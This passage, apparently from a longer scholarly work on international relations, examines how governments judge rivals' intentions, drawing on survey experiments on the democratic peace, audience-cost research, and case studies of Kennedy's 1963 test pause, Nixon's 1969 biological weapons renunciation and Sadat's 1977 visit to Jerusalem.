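Soviet suspicion drew on Marxism-Leninism, which taught that a capitalist state serves its ruling class, whose search for profit drives it towards imperialism and war. On this view, a president's goodwill mattered little because the ruling class would overrule or replace a president who harmed its interests. Khrushchev softened the doctrine in 1956, telling the party congress that war with the capitalist powers was no longer inevitable. But he gave much of the credit to the growing strength of the socialist countries, so Soviet leaders could read a Western concession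 as proof that strength worked. Similar assumptions shaped what Soviet intelligence looked for in 1983.

The Chinese public does not seem to be generally hostile to democracies. In *Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, Bell and Quek (2017) gave Chinese respondents a version of the nuclear scenario in which a country's missiles could reach China and its motives were unclear. Support for a strike was 38.8 percent if the country was not a democracy and 32.9 percent if it was (Bell and Quek 2018, appendix). This 5.9-point gap is roughly half the size of the British and American ones, but slightly larger than the effect of telling respondents that the country was China's ally.

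Bell and Quek checked whether Chinese respondents meant something else by "democracy". People who spoke a foreign language or followed international news showed about as large a gap as other respondents, though the gap almost disappeared among those who had recently been abroad. The finding is hard to reconcile with any theory in which citizens spare democracies because they live by democratic norms themselves. It may also be fragile, because in Suong, Desposato and Gartzke's *How 'Democratic' is the Democratic Peace?* (2020), Chinese respondents did not treat democracies differently once the researchers controlled for United Nations approval of the attack.

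### When the rival has a name

These experiments asked about an unnamed country. Research on how Americans and Chinese see each other is less encouraging.

Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) ran matching experiments in the United States and China and found security-dilemma thinking in both, especially among Chinese respondents. Asking some respondents to consider the other country's point of view often made them favour escalation, although diplomats often recommend this as a cure for misperception. Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, explains that the direction of this effect depended on what respondents already believed about the adversary, so someone who thinks a rival is greedy will attribute greedy plans to it.

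The effects of perspective taking vary across studies. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), which used replication data from both countries, found that perspective taking reduced support for escalation, while nationalism increased it. In *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, Casler and Groves asked nearly 5,000 Americans about a treaty on climate change or nuclear proliferation, after telling some of them to consider how the leader of China or India would see it. This instruction barely raised support for the treaty overall, though it had more effect on independents and moderate Republicans.

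People may also misjudge a rival's fears even when they try hard to understand them. Landau-Wells asked some Americans why climate change or illegal immigration worried them, and asked others to guess their reasons. The guessers did better than chance only if they also thought the issue dangerous, even though nobody was lying to them. An American official who sees nothing threatening in a free press may have similar trouble guessing why it alarms the Chinese Communist Party.

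Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, reminded Americans and Chinese of four things that theorists expect to calm a security dilemma: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, economic ties, nuclear weapons, and the other side's own fear. They ran the experiments in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. None of the reminders did much to reduce the sense of threat.

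A comparison of one democracy with one autocracy can't show that regime type causes the differences between the Chinese and American publics, because the two countries also differ in their history, media and power. In *Perceiving a Competitor*, a study for the US Army War College, Abbe (2026) offers a cultural explanation, that Americans tend to attribute behaviour to the actor's character while East Asians consider a wider range of causes. Abbe also reports that Chinese observers see the United States more negatively than Americans see China, although American views may be becoming just as negative. This is surprising if considering more causes makes people more forgiving.

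### What open debate reveals

Kydd argued in *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997) that democracies find it easier to show what they want. A democratic government has to defend its foreign policy to voters, legislators and journalists, and foreign governments can listen. If it wanted conquest, it would reveal that aim by having to win support for it. Foreign governments could also learn if it wanted only security, so Kydd expected that two democracies would rarely fall into a spiral.

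Much of the evidence in this argument is that a democracy's press and opposition have not exposed any greedy plans. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they have a 90 percent chance of exposing a greedy democracy's plans within ten years, and that a security seeker has no such plans to expose. Ten years without exposure are then ten times as likely from a security seeker as from a greedy democracy, which raises a rival's trust from 0.1 to 0.53. If the chance of exposure is 60 percent, trust rises only to 0.22. If the rival believes that the government controls the press, its trust does not change.

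Democracies do keep some plans secret. American presidents have repeatedly used covert force, even against other democracies, and Carnegie, Kertzer and Yarhi-Milo (2023) found that the public objects to this less than theories of the democratic peace assume. Kydd also suggested that observers could use other evidence, such as how a state treats its minorities and its weaker neighbours. An autocracy that persecutes dissidents does badly on its treatment of minorities. But a Soviet official in 1954, the year the CIA helped overthrow Guatemala's elected government, could have said that the United States did badly on its treatment of weaker neighbours.

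Open debate also produces contradictory statements. In August 1950 the US secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel cooperation for peace. The Truman administration disowned the speech, leaving Soviet readers to decide which official to believe. Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord, in *The Surprising Logic of Transparency* (1999), argued that openness can worsen crises because observers face too many messages and pick out those that confirm their fears. Kertzer and colleagues (2026) compared surveys from 2004 to 2024 and found that even American foreign policy elites thought the public more isolationist than it was.

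Rosato's *Against Optimism* rejects the argument that many weak clues can add up to a strong one. How much the clues add up to depends on whether they are independent. If a security seeker is 1.5 times as likely as another kind of state to produce each of four independent clues, it is about five times as likely to produce all four. A Soviet analyst who believed that one class owned the newspapers and ran both parties would attribute all four to the same source and count them as one.

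Elections also limit how long evidence of a democracy's intentions stays valid. In 2015 the United States agreed to ease sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme, and in 2018 it left the agreement under a new president. Iran could have read Barack Obama's intentions correctly and still misjudged American policy three years later. Research on alliances is divided on how serious this problem is. Brett Ashley Leeds (2003) found that democracies were less likely than other states to break alliance commitments in wartime, while Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch (2004) found them less reliable.

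### Audience costs in democracies and autocracies

Kenneth Schultz, in *Democracy and Coercive Diplomacy* (2001), explained how an opposition party can make a government's threats more believable. The opposition wants office, so it has reason to attack a threat that looks like a bluff and to support one that is popular and likely to work. When both parties support a threat, the target should take it seriously. Schultz found that targets were less likely to resist threats from democracies. Support from a hawkish opposition might likewise make an assurance more believable, because the rival could expect the assurance to survive the next election, but Schultz's evidence concerns threats.

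Jessica Weeks found in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that many autocracies share this advantage. A leader's threats are more credible if groups at home disapprove of backing down and can act together to punish it, and if foreigners can see this. Senior officials in a one-party state can sometimes remove a leader, as Khrushchev's colleagues did. In Weeks's data, threats from most kinds of autocracy were about as credible as those from democracies. Threats from personalist dictatorships, where the leader controls everyone who might punish a retreat, were less credible.

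In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012), Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser argued that much of the research claiming that democracies make more credible threats relied on a list of disputes in which many cases involved no real threat. When they looked only at explicit threats, they found that democracies did no better than other states. Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo (2021) found that the American public and a group of elite decision makers both saw democracies as less resolved than autocracies. This reputation would hurt a democracy making a threat, but it might help one trying to convince a rival that it didn't want a war.

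There is less evidence about promises of peace. Quek (2017) proposed that a leader who promises not to fight and then fights is penalized twice, once for the inconsistency and again by losing the approval the promise had earned. These penalties would let leaders commit credibly to peace, but the failed replications that Yoder reports leave this in doubt.

An autocrat can rely on sunk costs instead, since they don't require an audience that can punish the leader. With fewer opponents to win over, a dictator may also be able to make a bigger concession than a democratic leader, and to stick to a policy for decades. But having fewer opponents also makes it easier to reverse course. And if foreigners see no resistance to a concession, they may conclude that the dictator sacrificed little to make it.

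Secrecy adds to the problem, because outsiders fill the gaps with what they already believe. When Moscow announced in 1956 that it would cut its forces by 1.2 million men, Dulles remarked that he would rather have them standing guard than making atomic bombs. Holsti (1962), in *The Belief System and National Images*, studied Dulles's public statements and found that Dulles attributed friendlier Soviet behaviour to Soviet weakness, without changing his view of what Moscow wanted. Dulles treated almost any Soviet concession as if it belonged in the table's row for actions that both types are equally likely to take.

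Autocracies can send a more visible signal by allowing or preventing nationalist protests. Jessica Chen Weiss argued in *Powerful Patriots* (2014) that the Chinese government takes a risk when it allows anti-foreign demonstrations, because they may turn against the government or become hard to stop. Allowing them therefore shows resolve, while preventing them can show that Beijing wants good relations, because doing so angers nationalists at home. The government allowed large protests after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, but prevented them in 2001 after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane. The restraint in 2001 was only partly reassuring, because a greedy state that was still too weak for a confrontation would also have wanted to prevent protests.

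Chinese leaders may also be able to manage the public's reaction. Quek and Johnston (2018) asked Chinese respondents in 2015 about a leader who made concessions in a territorial dispute. Approval rose if the leader cited China's peaceful identity, the cost to development or United Nations mediation, and fell if the leader backed down under American military threats. A democracy that wants a concession from Beijing may therefore do better without a public threat. But if leaders can persuade the public this easily, public opinion doesn't constrain them much.

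### From survey respondents to leaders

Most of these experiments studied ordinary people, who don't decide whether to go to war. That may matter less than critics suppose. Kertzer (2022) compared 162 pairs of results from experiments on both political elites and the public, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate the difference between the two groups.

Leaders, however, decide in groups. Wayne and colleagues (2025) found that groups start with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals do, and revise them less when new information arrives. If groups judge intentions the same way, first impressions of a rival's regime will influence cabinets more than they influence individual survey respondents. Kertzer and colleagues (2022) showed that groups are also no better than individuals at resisting reactive devaluation, the habit of thinking less of an offer because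 an adversary made it.

Governments also have information that survey respondents lack, and different parts of a government use it differently. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo 2013) examines how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged Soviet intentions and how Britain judged Nazi Germany's. Leaders gave weight to vivid impressions, including those from personal meetings, while intelligence services paid more attention to military capabilities. A signal could therefore persuade a president without persuading the president's analysts.

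Public attitudes also affect policy differently in democracies and autocracies. *Public Opinion and Decisions about Military Force in Democracies* (Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo, 2020) found that members of the Israeli parliament were more willing to use force when they learned that the public supported it. The Chinese public is reluctant to strike democracies, but it has no comparable way to influence its leaders through elections. Chinese elites may not share that reluctance, either. In five surveys summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, they favoured military strength even more than the general public did.

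Nearly all the politicians in these experiments serve democracies. Researchers have not tested the nuclear scenario on top autocratic leaders, such as the members of China's Politburo Standing Committee, so evidence about how such leaders read democratic signals has to come from archives and from what they did when a democracy made the first move.

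## Two American acts of unilateral restraint: the 1963 test pause and the 1969 biological weapons renunciation

Twice in the 1960s an American president gave something up before the Soviet Union had promised to do the same. John F. Kennedy stopped nuclear tests in the atmosphere in June 1963, and eight weeks later the two countries signed a treaty. Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and by the end of 1971 the Soviet leadership had ordered a huge secret expansion of its own biological weapons programme.

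### Osgood's plan for small steps

The psychologist Charles Osgood had worked out a method for such gestures, which he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction (GRIT), in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). Supporters often pointed out that no treaty had created the arms race. One supporter, quoted in *Unilateral Initiatives*, describes the arms race as a long series of unilateral steps by each side, which suggested that unilateral steps might also undo it.

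Under GRIT, a government announces a small conciliatory step in advance and invites its rival to respond in kind. It takes the step on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything. It keeps its ability to retaliate throughout, so a rival that exploits the step gains little. If the rival reciprocates, the next step is larger. If not, the government keeps taking small steps for a while anyway. Osgood recommended a "measured response" to any hostile move, firm enough to show that the government was not weak but mild enough to leave room for further progress.

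These precautions make the steps safe to take, and therefore easy to fake. Kydd would call them low-stake moves, and a suspicious rival should learn only a little from them. Suppose the rival's trust is 0.1 and each step is 1.5 times as likely to come from a security seeker as from a greedy state. Four independent steps would raise its trust to 0.36, and six would raise it to 0.56, just past the level at which a security seeker cooperates in the single-round game. So persistence can work. But a greedy state that knew Osgood's strategy would willingly take six trivial steps too, and they would then be no evidence at all, so most of the reassurance has to come from the later, larger steps.

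GRIT also assumes that both governments would want an agreement if they trusted each other. *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* (Evangelista, 2011) examines a case where that was untrue. By May 1955 the two sides were close to agreeing on the main terms of a disarmament treaty, but the talks failed. Declassified American documents indicate that Washington did not want an agreement at the time, and easing its mistrust would not have changed that.

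### Kennedy's pause

The nuclear powers had already tried a pause in testing. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) recounts that Moscow announced in March 1958 that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did too. A moratorium began seven months later, after many hurried tests. It lasted until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the United States was testing in the atmosphere again by April 1962.

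According to a history from the Hoover Institution, Kennedy decided within three months of taking office to continue President Eisenhower's pursuit of a ban on all nuclear tests. The negotiators could not agree on inspections. A small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the Americans wanted more visits to suspicious sites than Khrushchev would allow.

On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University in Washington, Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude towards the Soviet Union and spoke of what its people had suffered in the Second World War. He then announced that American, British and Soviet negotiators would meet in Moscow to discuss a nuclear test ban, and that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Kennedy said the pledge was no substitute for a treaty, but he hoped it would help to achieve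 one.

A series of steps followed over the next four months:

| Date in 1963 | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 June | The Soviet Union drops its objection to sending United Nations observers to Yemen. The United States later stops opposing full status for Hungary's UN delegation. |
| Mid-June | Soviet newspapers print Kennedy's speech in full, and Soviet stations stop jamming the Voice of America. Khrushchev welcomes the speech and says that the Soviet Union will stop producing strategic bombers. |
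| 20 June | The two governments agree to set up a "hotline" between Washington and Moscow. |
| 2 July | Khrushchev proposes a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, leaving out underground tests. |
| 5 August | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty on those lines. |
| October | Kennedy approves wheat sales to the Soviet Union, and both governments support a UN resolution against putting nuclear weapons in orbit. |

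Leaving out underground tests got rid of the dispute over inspections. It also allowed both countries to go on testing underground for decades.

### Did the pause cause the thaw?

In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated these months in 1963 as a real-world trial of the psychological theory behind GRIT, in which small, mostly symbolic gestures prepared the way for a treaty. By his account, the trial ended because of its success. In the autumn, the administration worried that public hopes for further agreements were too high, West Germany was objecting more and more bitterly, and an election year was approaching. Matthew Bunn, in the Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today*, counts reciprocal cuts in defence budgets, troops in Central Europe and the production of fissile material as part of the same process, and adds that Etzioni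 missed the initiatives that continued under President Johnson.

An essay in The New York Review of Books argues instead that the treaty might never have come about without the shock of the Cuban missile crisis the previous October and Khrushchev's political desperation. Khrushchev needed relief from the cost of the arms race, because destalinization could survive only if international tension eased and Soviet living standards rose sharply. He was also quarrelling with China. Chinese and Soviet officials held bitter talks on ideology in Moscow that July, which broke down just as the test ban negotiators were making progress.

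The order of events also rules out the strongest version of Etzioni's argument. Khrushchev had agreed to the Moscow talks before Kennedy announced the pause, so the pause can't have caused them.

But the missile crisis doesn't explain the timing very well either. It ended in October 1962, and Soviet propaganda on disarmament was still getting harsher between March and May 1963. The propaganda softened only in June, then became harsher again in October. Something in June seems to have made a difference, and the speech is the obvious candidate, although the agreement to hold talks came in the same week.

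The two explanations are compatible. The crisis and the cost of weapons gave both governments a reason to want a deal, but they still needed a safe way to start. A public first step that is easy to answer can provide one. On this reading, Kennedy's pause helped by giving Khrushchev an obvious next move, even if it didn't change his opinion of American intentions. The same approach would fail with a rival that didn't already want an agreement, as when Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in 1985 and the United States kept testing.

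### Nixon gives up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would dispose of its stocks and limit its biological research to defence. He extended the renunciation to toxins in February 1970. Nixon explained in his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969) that nobody had reviewed these policies for more than 15 years and that their objectives had become unclear.

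A classified order of the same day, the US State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), required officials to treat chemical and biological weapons as separate subjects. It limited the biological programme to defensive work, but allowed research into offensive uses where defence required it. The secret order matched the public promise, which is good evidence that Nixon meant it, but Soviet officials couldn't read the order.

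The United States gave up little that it needed. Susan Wright describes the policy as something of a compromise with its critics, in which Nixon renounced the weapons with the least military use and kept the option of using herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam. Yet the biological weapons programme had finally come to fruition after 25 years of work, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology.

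The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had sent Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, a memorandum urging renunciation that September. Meselson later told PBS's *Plague War* that the advisers thought the United States didn't need biological weapons because it could already destroy whole countries with nuclear weapons. They saw no reason to pioneer a second way of doing so that others could copy. He called it a myth that they had thought biological weapons ineffective.

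That was a sound argument for renunciation, but it weakened the signal, because a greedy United States with a large nuclear arsenal would have had just as much reason to keep biological weapons out of other countries' hands.

### What Moscow could see

Soviet officials could observe the end of the known American programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, notes that American and foreign journalists watched the weapons being destroyed. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a delegation to former weapons laboratories that were about to become cancer research centres. Petrovsky complained afterwards that the visit had been superficial.

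The Soviets could not confirm that the United States had no second, hidden programme. A laboratory working on vaccines and one working on weapons may use the same equipment and the same germs, and the United States had many laboratories. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 did not solve this problem. Britain's draft had provided for on-site verification, but the final text that the Americans and Soviets negotiated left it out (Leitenberg 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*).

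Petrovsky's visit also came too late to influence the Soviet decision to expand, which Leitenberg dates to the end of 1971, some eight months earlier.

### Did Soviet officials really disbelieve Nixon?

Many people lower in the Soviet system were told that the renunciation was a fraud. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas interviewed former weapons scientists for their 2012 history of the Soviet programme. The scientists all said they had to attend KGB briefings, where they were told that the Americans were still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some of the scientists found this crude. Leitenberg's 2013 lecture slides for the University of Maryland add that the KGB never showed them any evidence.

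Some senior officials stood to gain from the story. Zilinskas identifies the two main advocates of expansion as the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who wanted money for genetics, and General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the military programme. Smirnov had to answer colleagues who thought nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary, and Nixon's decision may have strengthened their case. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably replied that the Americans had lied and moved the work to companies and universities. Soviet military intelligence, the GRU, would have been a useful ally because it routinely exaggerated American capabilities.

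American openness may have made matters worse. In 1970 a US Army journal for senior officers published an article about the possibility of "ethnic weapons", which would harm only people with certain inherited weaknesses. In the Soviet Union, such an article would almost always have meant that the government approved of the idea. Zilinskas suspects Soviet officers read the American article the same way.

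None of this shows what the leaders believed. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of the KGB and GRU, who saw the raw intelligence, must have known that the American programme was over. Another essay in The New York Review of Books argues that the Soviet authorities saw the convention as an excellent chance to gain a monopoly on biological weapons, and told their scientists that the convention was a cover for American work. If so, top Soviet leaders understood the signal and took advantage of it.

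The evidence doesn't settle the matter, because Soviet documents from the time are still classified and most of the witnesses were civilian scientists without clearance to know about high-level decisions. Their testimony is good evidence of what the KGB told them but weak evidence of what General Secretary Leonid Brezhnev and his colleagues thought.

### The American deception operation

American agencies may have undermined Nixon's signal. From the mid-1960s the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. Their channels included Dmitri Polyakov, a GRU officer secretly working for the United States. Leitenberg writes that after November 1969 they also used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the United States still had a covert offensive programme. The CIA and the National Security Council did not find out about the operation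 until 1971, and it ended by the middle of that year.

The former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff brought the affair to wider attention in *Polyakov's Run* (2000), where he asked whether American intelligence had been a little too clever. Leitenberg and Zilinskas at first took its possible effects seriously. In their book they call the deception "a horrendous mistake", and according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, they believed it may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief. In a stronger passage, quoted in the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), they write that it may have led to the massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax.

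Two years later Leitenberg concluded that the operation had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the convention. The available Central Committee papers never mention the operation, and none of the people he interviewed had heard of it. Soviet intelligence also seems never to have found a site of the supposed American work.

This silence is weaker evidence than it seems, because the papers date from 1986 to 1992, at least 14 years after the decision, and very few people would have known what a double agent had reported in 1970. The false messages also arrived while Soviet officials were considering the expansion, which is consistent with their having influenced it. But the scientists and generals pushing for the expansion had their own reasons, and GRU officers could exaggerate without American help. There is good evidence that the operation took place, but we can only guess whether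 it changed any decision in Moscow.

### Why the two acts turned out differently

Neither act required much sacrifice, even from a state feigning good intentions. When Kennedy announced the pause, the United States had recently finished a large series of atmospheric tests and could continue testing underground, so a greedy United States could have paused on the same terms. It could have imitated Nixon's renunciation even more easily by closing the known laboratories and opening secret ones.

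The larger difference was how much each act required Moscow to take on trust. An atmospheric explosion releases radioactive debris that other countries can detect. If the United States had broken its pause, Soviet scientists would soon have known, and the Soviet Union could have resumed its own tests. Khrushchev could therefore accept the arrangement even if he thought Kennedy would exploit Soviet restraint whenever he could. Because cooperating risked so little, it revealed little about either side, and the treaty is poor evidence that the Soviet leadership had come to trust the United States.

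The incentives to cheat were different too. Kennedy's pause applied only as long as others refrained from testing, so a Soviet test would have ended it. Nixon's renunciation had no such condition, and the Soviet Union could hope to build a monopoly on biological weapons in secret without provoking the Americans into restarting their program. A greedy Soviet leader would therefore have had a reason to build the weapons even if he believed Nixon.

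Domestic politics may also have played a part. Bowen (2021), in *Getting Your Message Across*, argues that leaders believe a rival's reassurance when the rival's leader takes a political risk to give it, for instance by defying the military. Kennedy had to publicly win over wary generals and two-thirds of the Senate to get the treaty ratified. By contrast, Nixon's own defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had asked for the review that led to the renunciation. But Bowen tested the argument on nine Soviet signals to Washington, so it may not apply to American signals to Moscow. A Soviet official who thought that one class controlled both the White House and the Senate might have seen little risk in a Senate debate.

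Regime type mattered more in 1969 than in 1963 because Soviet officials had to guess more about what the Americans were doing. Their own government hid weapons work inside civilian institutes, so it was natural to suppose that the Americans could too. Inspections might have helped, but would have had to overcome the same suspicion.

In December 1991 a Soviet delegation toured Fort Detrick in Maryland, the former centre of the American programme. Its members included Kanatjan Alibekov, who had directed the concealment of the Soviet programme since 1988 and later moved to the United States as Ken Alibek. In *Biohazard*, Alibek recalls that before they left, the head of his organisation told a colleague to come back with evidence of American weapons whatever they saw. At Fort Detrick the visitors insisted on inspecting a round building that Soviet intelligence had identified as a test chamber,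 and found that it held road salt. Their hosts answered questions so readily that Alibek despaired of learning anything beyond what they said, and the Americans' smiles made the visitors more wary.

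## Sadat's visit to Jerusalem in 1977

Kennedy and Nixon gave up things the United States could spare. Anwar Sadat, the president of Egypt, took a larger risk on 19 November 1977, when he flew to Israel while the two countries were still at war. No Arab leader had made such a visit before. Sixteen months later, Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty.

### What Israelis believed about Egypt

In October 1973 Sadat had joined Syria in a surprise attack on Israel. A former Israeli intelligence officer, writing in The Cairo Review (2023), recalls that Israel's leaders had ignored or belittled Sadat's peace overtures before the war, while its intelligence services missed or dismissed signs of the coming attack. After 1973 few Israelis wanted to be taken by surprise again.

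The pollster Tsiyona Peled, in *Public Opinion in Israel*, describes a deep-rooted fear that the Arabs' real aim was to destroy Israel rather than to recover the land Israel had occupied in 1967. An offer of peace in return for land would have done little to reassure anyone who believed this, because an Egypt that planned to attack again would also have wanted the land.

Private messages did not remove the fear. Document summaries in the Israel State Archives' *No More War* (2017) record a secret meeting in Morocco in September 1977 between the Israeli foreign minister, Moshe Dayan, and the Egyptian deputy prime minister, Hassan Tuhami. Tuhami said that Sadat had confidence in Menachem Begin's new government but would meet Begin only after he accepted the principle of leaving occupied Arab land. Egypt could have denied the meeting, so it risked little by giving these assurances. They may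 have affected Sadat more than the Israelis. According to Mahmood, in *Sadat and Camp David Reappraised*, the talks convinced Sadat that he should go to Jerusalem.

### The offer, the warning and the speech

On 9 November Sadat told the Egyptian parliament that he would go to the ends of the earth for peace, even to the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Shoufani (1978) collected the Israeli response in *The Reaction in Israel to the Sadat Initiative*. Officials joked about the offer and took it for rhetoric. The newspaper *Haaretz* warned that Sadat might be trying to get the Americans to pressure Israel, but also urged the government to invite him. Begin sent a written invitation on 15 November.

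That same day the Israeli chief of staff, Mordechai Gur, suggested in a newspaper interview that the visit might be a cover for military preparations. Gur had not cleared the interview, and the defence minister, Ezer Weizman, reprimanded him but did not dismiss him. The suspicion had some basis, since Egypt had disguised its preparations for the 1973 war as an exercise.

Ynet's *40 years since Sadat visit* recounts that Sadat landed on a Saturday evening, with Israeli snipers on the rooftops. *Transcripts of Anwar el-Sadat and Menahem Begin Addresses to the Israeli Parliament* (1977) records his speech to the Knesset the next day. Sadat said he knew some people thought he was hiding plans for a new war. He said that Egypt accepted Israel as a neighbour and would agree to any international guarantees Israel wanted. He also demanded complete withdrawal from the land taken in 1967, including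 Arab Jerusalem, called for a Palestinian state and ruled out a separate peace. He described suspicion between the two sides as a psychological barrier that made up 70 percent of the problem.

Most Israelis thought the speech was hardline. One member of the Knesset, Moshe Shamir, complained that it did not match the act of coming. Sadat's terms for peace had not changed, so if the visit reassured anyone, it was mainly because of what he risked by making it.

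### Would a leader planning an attack have paid the price?

Sadat recognised Israel before receiving anything in return. Until 1977 peace with Israel was a supreme taboo in Egypt, and INSS's *השלום עם ישראל* (2024) notes that Sadat himself had done more than most to strengthen it, giving it religious depth. The Israeli journalist Uri Avnery wrote that Sadat had made the full sacrifice for the visit while Begin had made none. But a leader planning a surprise attack might have made the same sacrifice, since he could have taken back his words on the day of the attack and a victory would have excused them. Cairo also kept the option of backing out. A diplomatic source quoted in Kramer's *Barbara Walters, impresario of peace* said that Egyptian ambassadors had orders to treat the trip as an exceptional manoeuvre, not as a signal for warmer contacts.

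Egypt's foreign minister, Ismail Fahmy, resigned two days before the trip, and so did the official next in line. Israelis could see from the resignations that the policy was doing Sadat some political harm at home. But a leader planning to deceive Israel could also have accepted the loss of two ministers, and the backlash in Egypt was milder than many foreigners expected. According to a late November 1977 press commentary in the CIA's files, Egyptians had acclaimed Sadat, though some had expected the army and the public to tear him to shreds.

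The damage to Egypt's alliances is better evidence of Sadat's intentions. The 1973 attack had relied on Syria to open a second front and on Arab oil producers to punish Israel's supporters. After the visit, militant Arab governments called Sadat a traitor, and within weeks Syria, Libya, Algeria, South Yemen and the Palestine Liberation Organisation (PLO) had formed a front against him. A leader preparing for war would have been wrecking a coalition he was about to need. A leader who wanted peace would lose the same allies but need them less, and this difference is what lets an act separate the two types in Kydd's game.

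Two facts weaken even this evidence. First, Sadat may not have expected the cost to be so high. Avnery, who interviewed him, recalled for Web of Stories that Sadat was sure the other Arabs would get used to the idea within months. If he expected a small cost, his willingness to bear it is weaker evidence of his motives. Second, Israeli intelligence also underestimated the cost at first. The Jerusalem Post's *Defense Ministry reveals new details on Sadat's historic visit to Israel* reports that the head of military intelligence, Shlomo Gazit, told the General Staff that only Libya and Iraq opposed the visit and that the speech had gone down well in Syria.

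Sadat also risked his life. Begin's adviser on Arab affairs feared for Sadat's safety at prayers in the al-Aqsa mosque and proposed limiting the number of worshippers. The danger alone revealed little about Sadat's intentions, because an assassin would have been as dangerous to a dishonest visitor as to an honest one. But a leader plotting a surprise attack had no need to take that risk, since Egypt had achieved surprise in 1973 without such a visit.

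Gur's theory therefore looks weak, but the visit did less to answer other sceptics. A leader who wanted the United States to put pressure on Israel might well have made the same trip, and so might one who was too weak to fight. Weizman told the generals that the state of Egypt's army worried Sadat, and that Egypt's break with Moscow had helped to bring him to Jerusalem. On that view, even a greedy Egypt would have wanted peace in 1977, and Israel still had to ask what Egypt would want once its army had recovered.

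### What changed in Israel

Peled's institute had been polling Jewish adults in Israel's larger cities for years, usually 500 to 600 at a time. Just after the visit, 94 percent of respondents believed Egypt was interested in peace. The share who called Israel's situation good or very good rose from 22 percent before the announcement to 55 percent.

Belief in Egypt's wish for peace fell to 50 percent in the months after the Camp David summit of September 1978, then recovered to 73 percent by June 1979, after the treaty. Peled attributes the drop to the difficulty of the negotiations and to everything after the visit seeming dull by comparison.

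Israelis also believed Sadat was sincere but did not accept his terms. In a January 1978 poll reported in JTA's *Majority of Israelis Opposed to Withdrawal from Occupied Territories*, 87 percent ruled out talks with the PLO and 91 percent rejected a Palestinian state. They were more flexible about a specific bargain. The CIA's *National Intelligence Daily Cable* (1978) reported just before Camp David that more than 60 percent would have returned some of the West Bank for an agreement with Egypt.

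Sadat quickly convinced the politicians he met that he was sincere. According to Weizman's account in the Israel State Archives, Sadat told him, "Believe me, no more war. I am a man of my word." On 24 November Begin, his deputy Yigael Yadin, Weizman and Dayan told the cabinet that the Egyptians genuinely wanted an agreement.

The generals were more divided. Minutes published by Israel's Ministry of Defense show them arguing over whether the visit was a brilliant ruse or a real initiative. Gur was still sceptical and reported an order to prepare the army's reserve stores for war. Rafael Eitan, who soon succeeded him, defended Sadat. Egypt's forces were the same size after the visit as before it, so the generals' doubts fit Yarhi-Milo's finding that leaders give weight to personal impressions while intelligence services look at capabilities.

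### From Jerusalem to the treaty

Political talks opened in January 1978, and Sadat broke them off within days. Israelis noticed that he was giving threatening interviews less than two months after laying a wreath at Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial. According to JTA, hawks argued that a long-term settlement could not rest on the goodwill of one Arab leader.

Contacts continued, and in July Weizman came back from a meeting with Sadat in Salzburg convinced that Sadat still wanted a treaty. In September President Jimmy Carter brought Sadat and Begin to Camp David, the presidential retreat in Maryland, where they reached an agreement after 12 days. The details took another six months of intense American-led negotiation, according to Gallup. Egypt and Israel signed the treaty on 26 March 1979.

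### Binding oneself

Zeev Maoz and Dan Felsenthal's 1987 article on self-binding commitments offers another way to think about a move like Sadat's. A state makes such a commitment when it gives up an option in advance, without waiting for its rival to promise anything. According to Reisinger's *2 x 2 Games of Commitment in World Politics* (1989), only one side has a reason to commit itself in the three games they studied. That side commits to a dominated strategy, which would otherwise serve it worse than another option whatever the rival did, and both sides gain.

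A game with invented rankings, from 4 for the best outcome to 1 for the worst, shows how this can make sense:

| | Israel returns Sinai | Israel keeps Sinai |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt gives up the option of war | Egypt 3, Israel 4 | Egypt 1, Israel 3 |
| Egypt keeps the option of war | Egypt 4, Israel 1 | Egypt 2, Israel 2 |

Whatever Israel does, Egypt is better off keeping the option of war. Israel knows this, so it keeps Sinai, and each side gets a payoff of 2. If Egypt could irrevocably give up war, Israel would prefer to return Sinai and have a settled peace, which would leave both better off. Israel cannot go first, because if it committed to returning Sinai, Egypt would take the land and keep the option of war.

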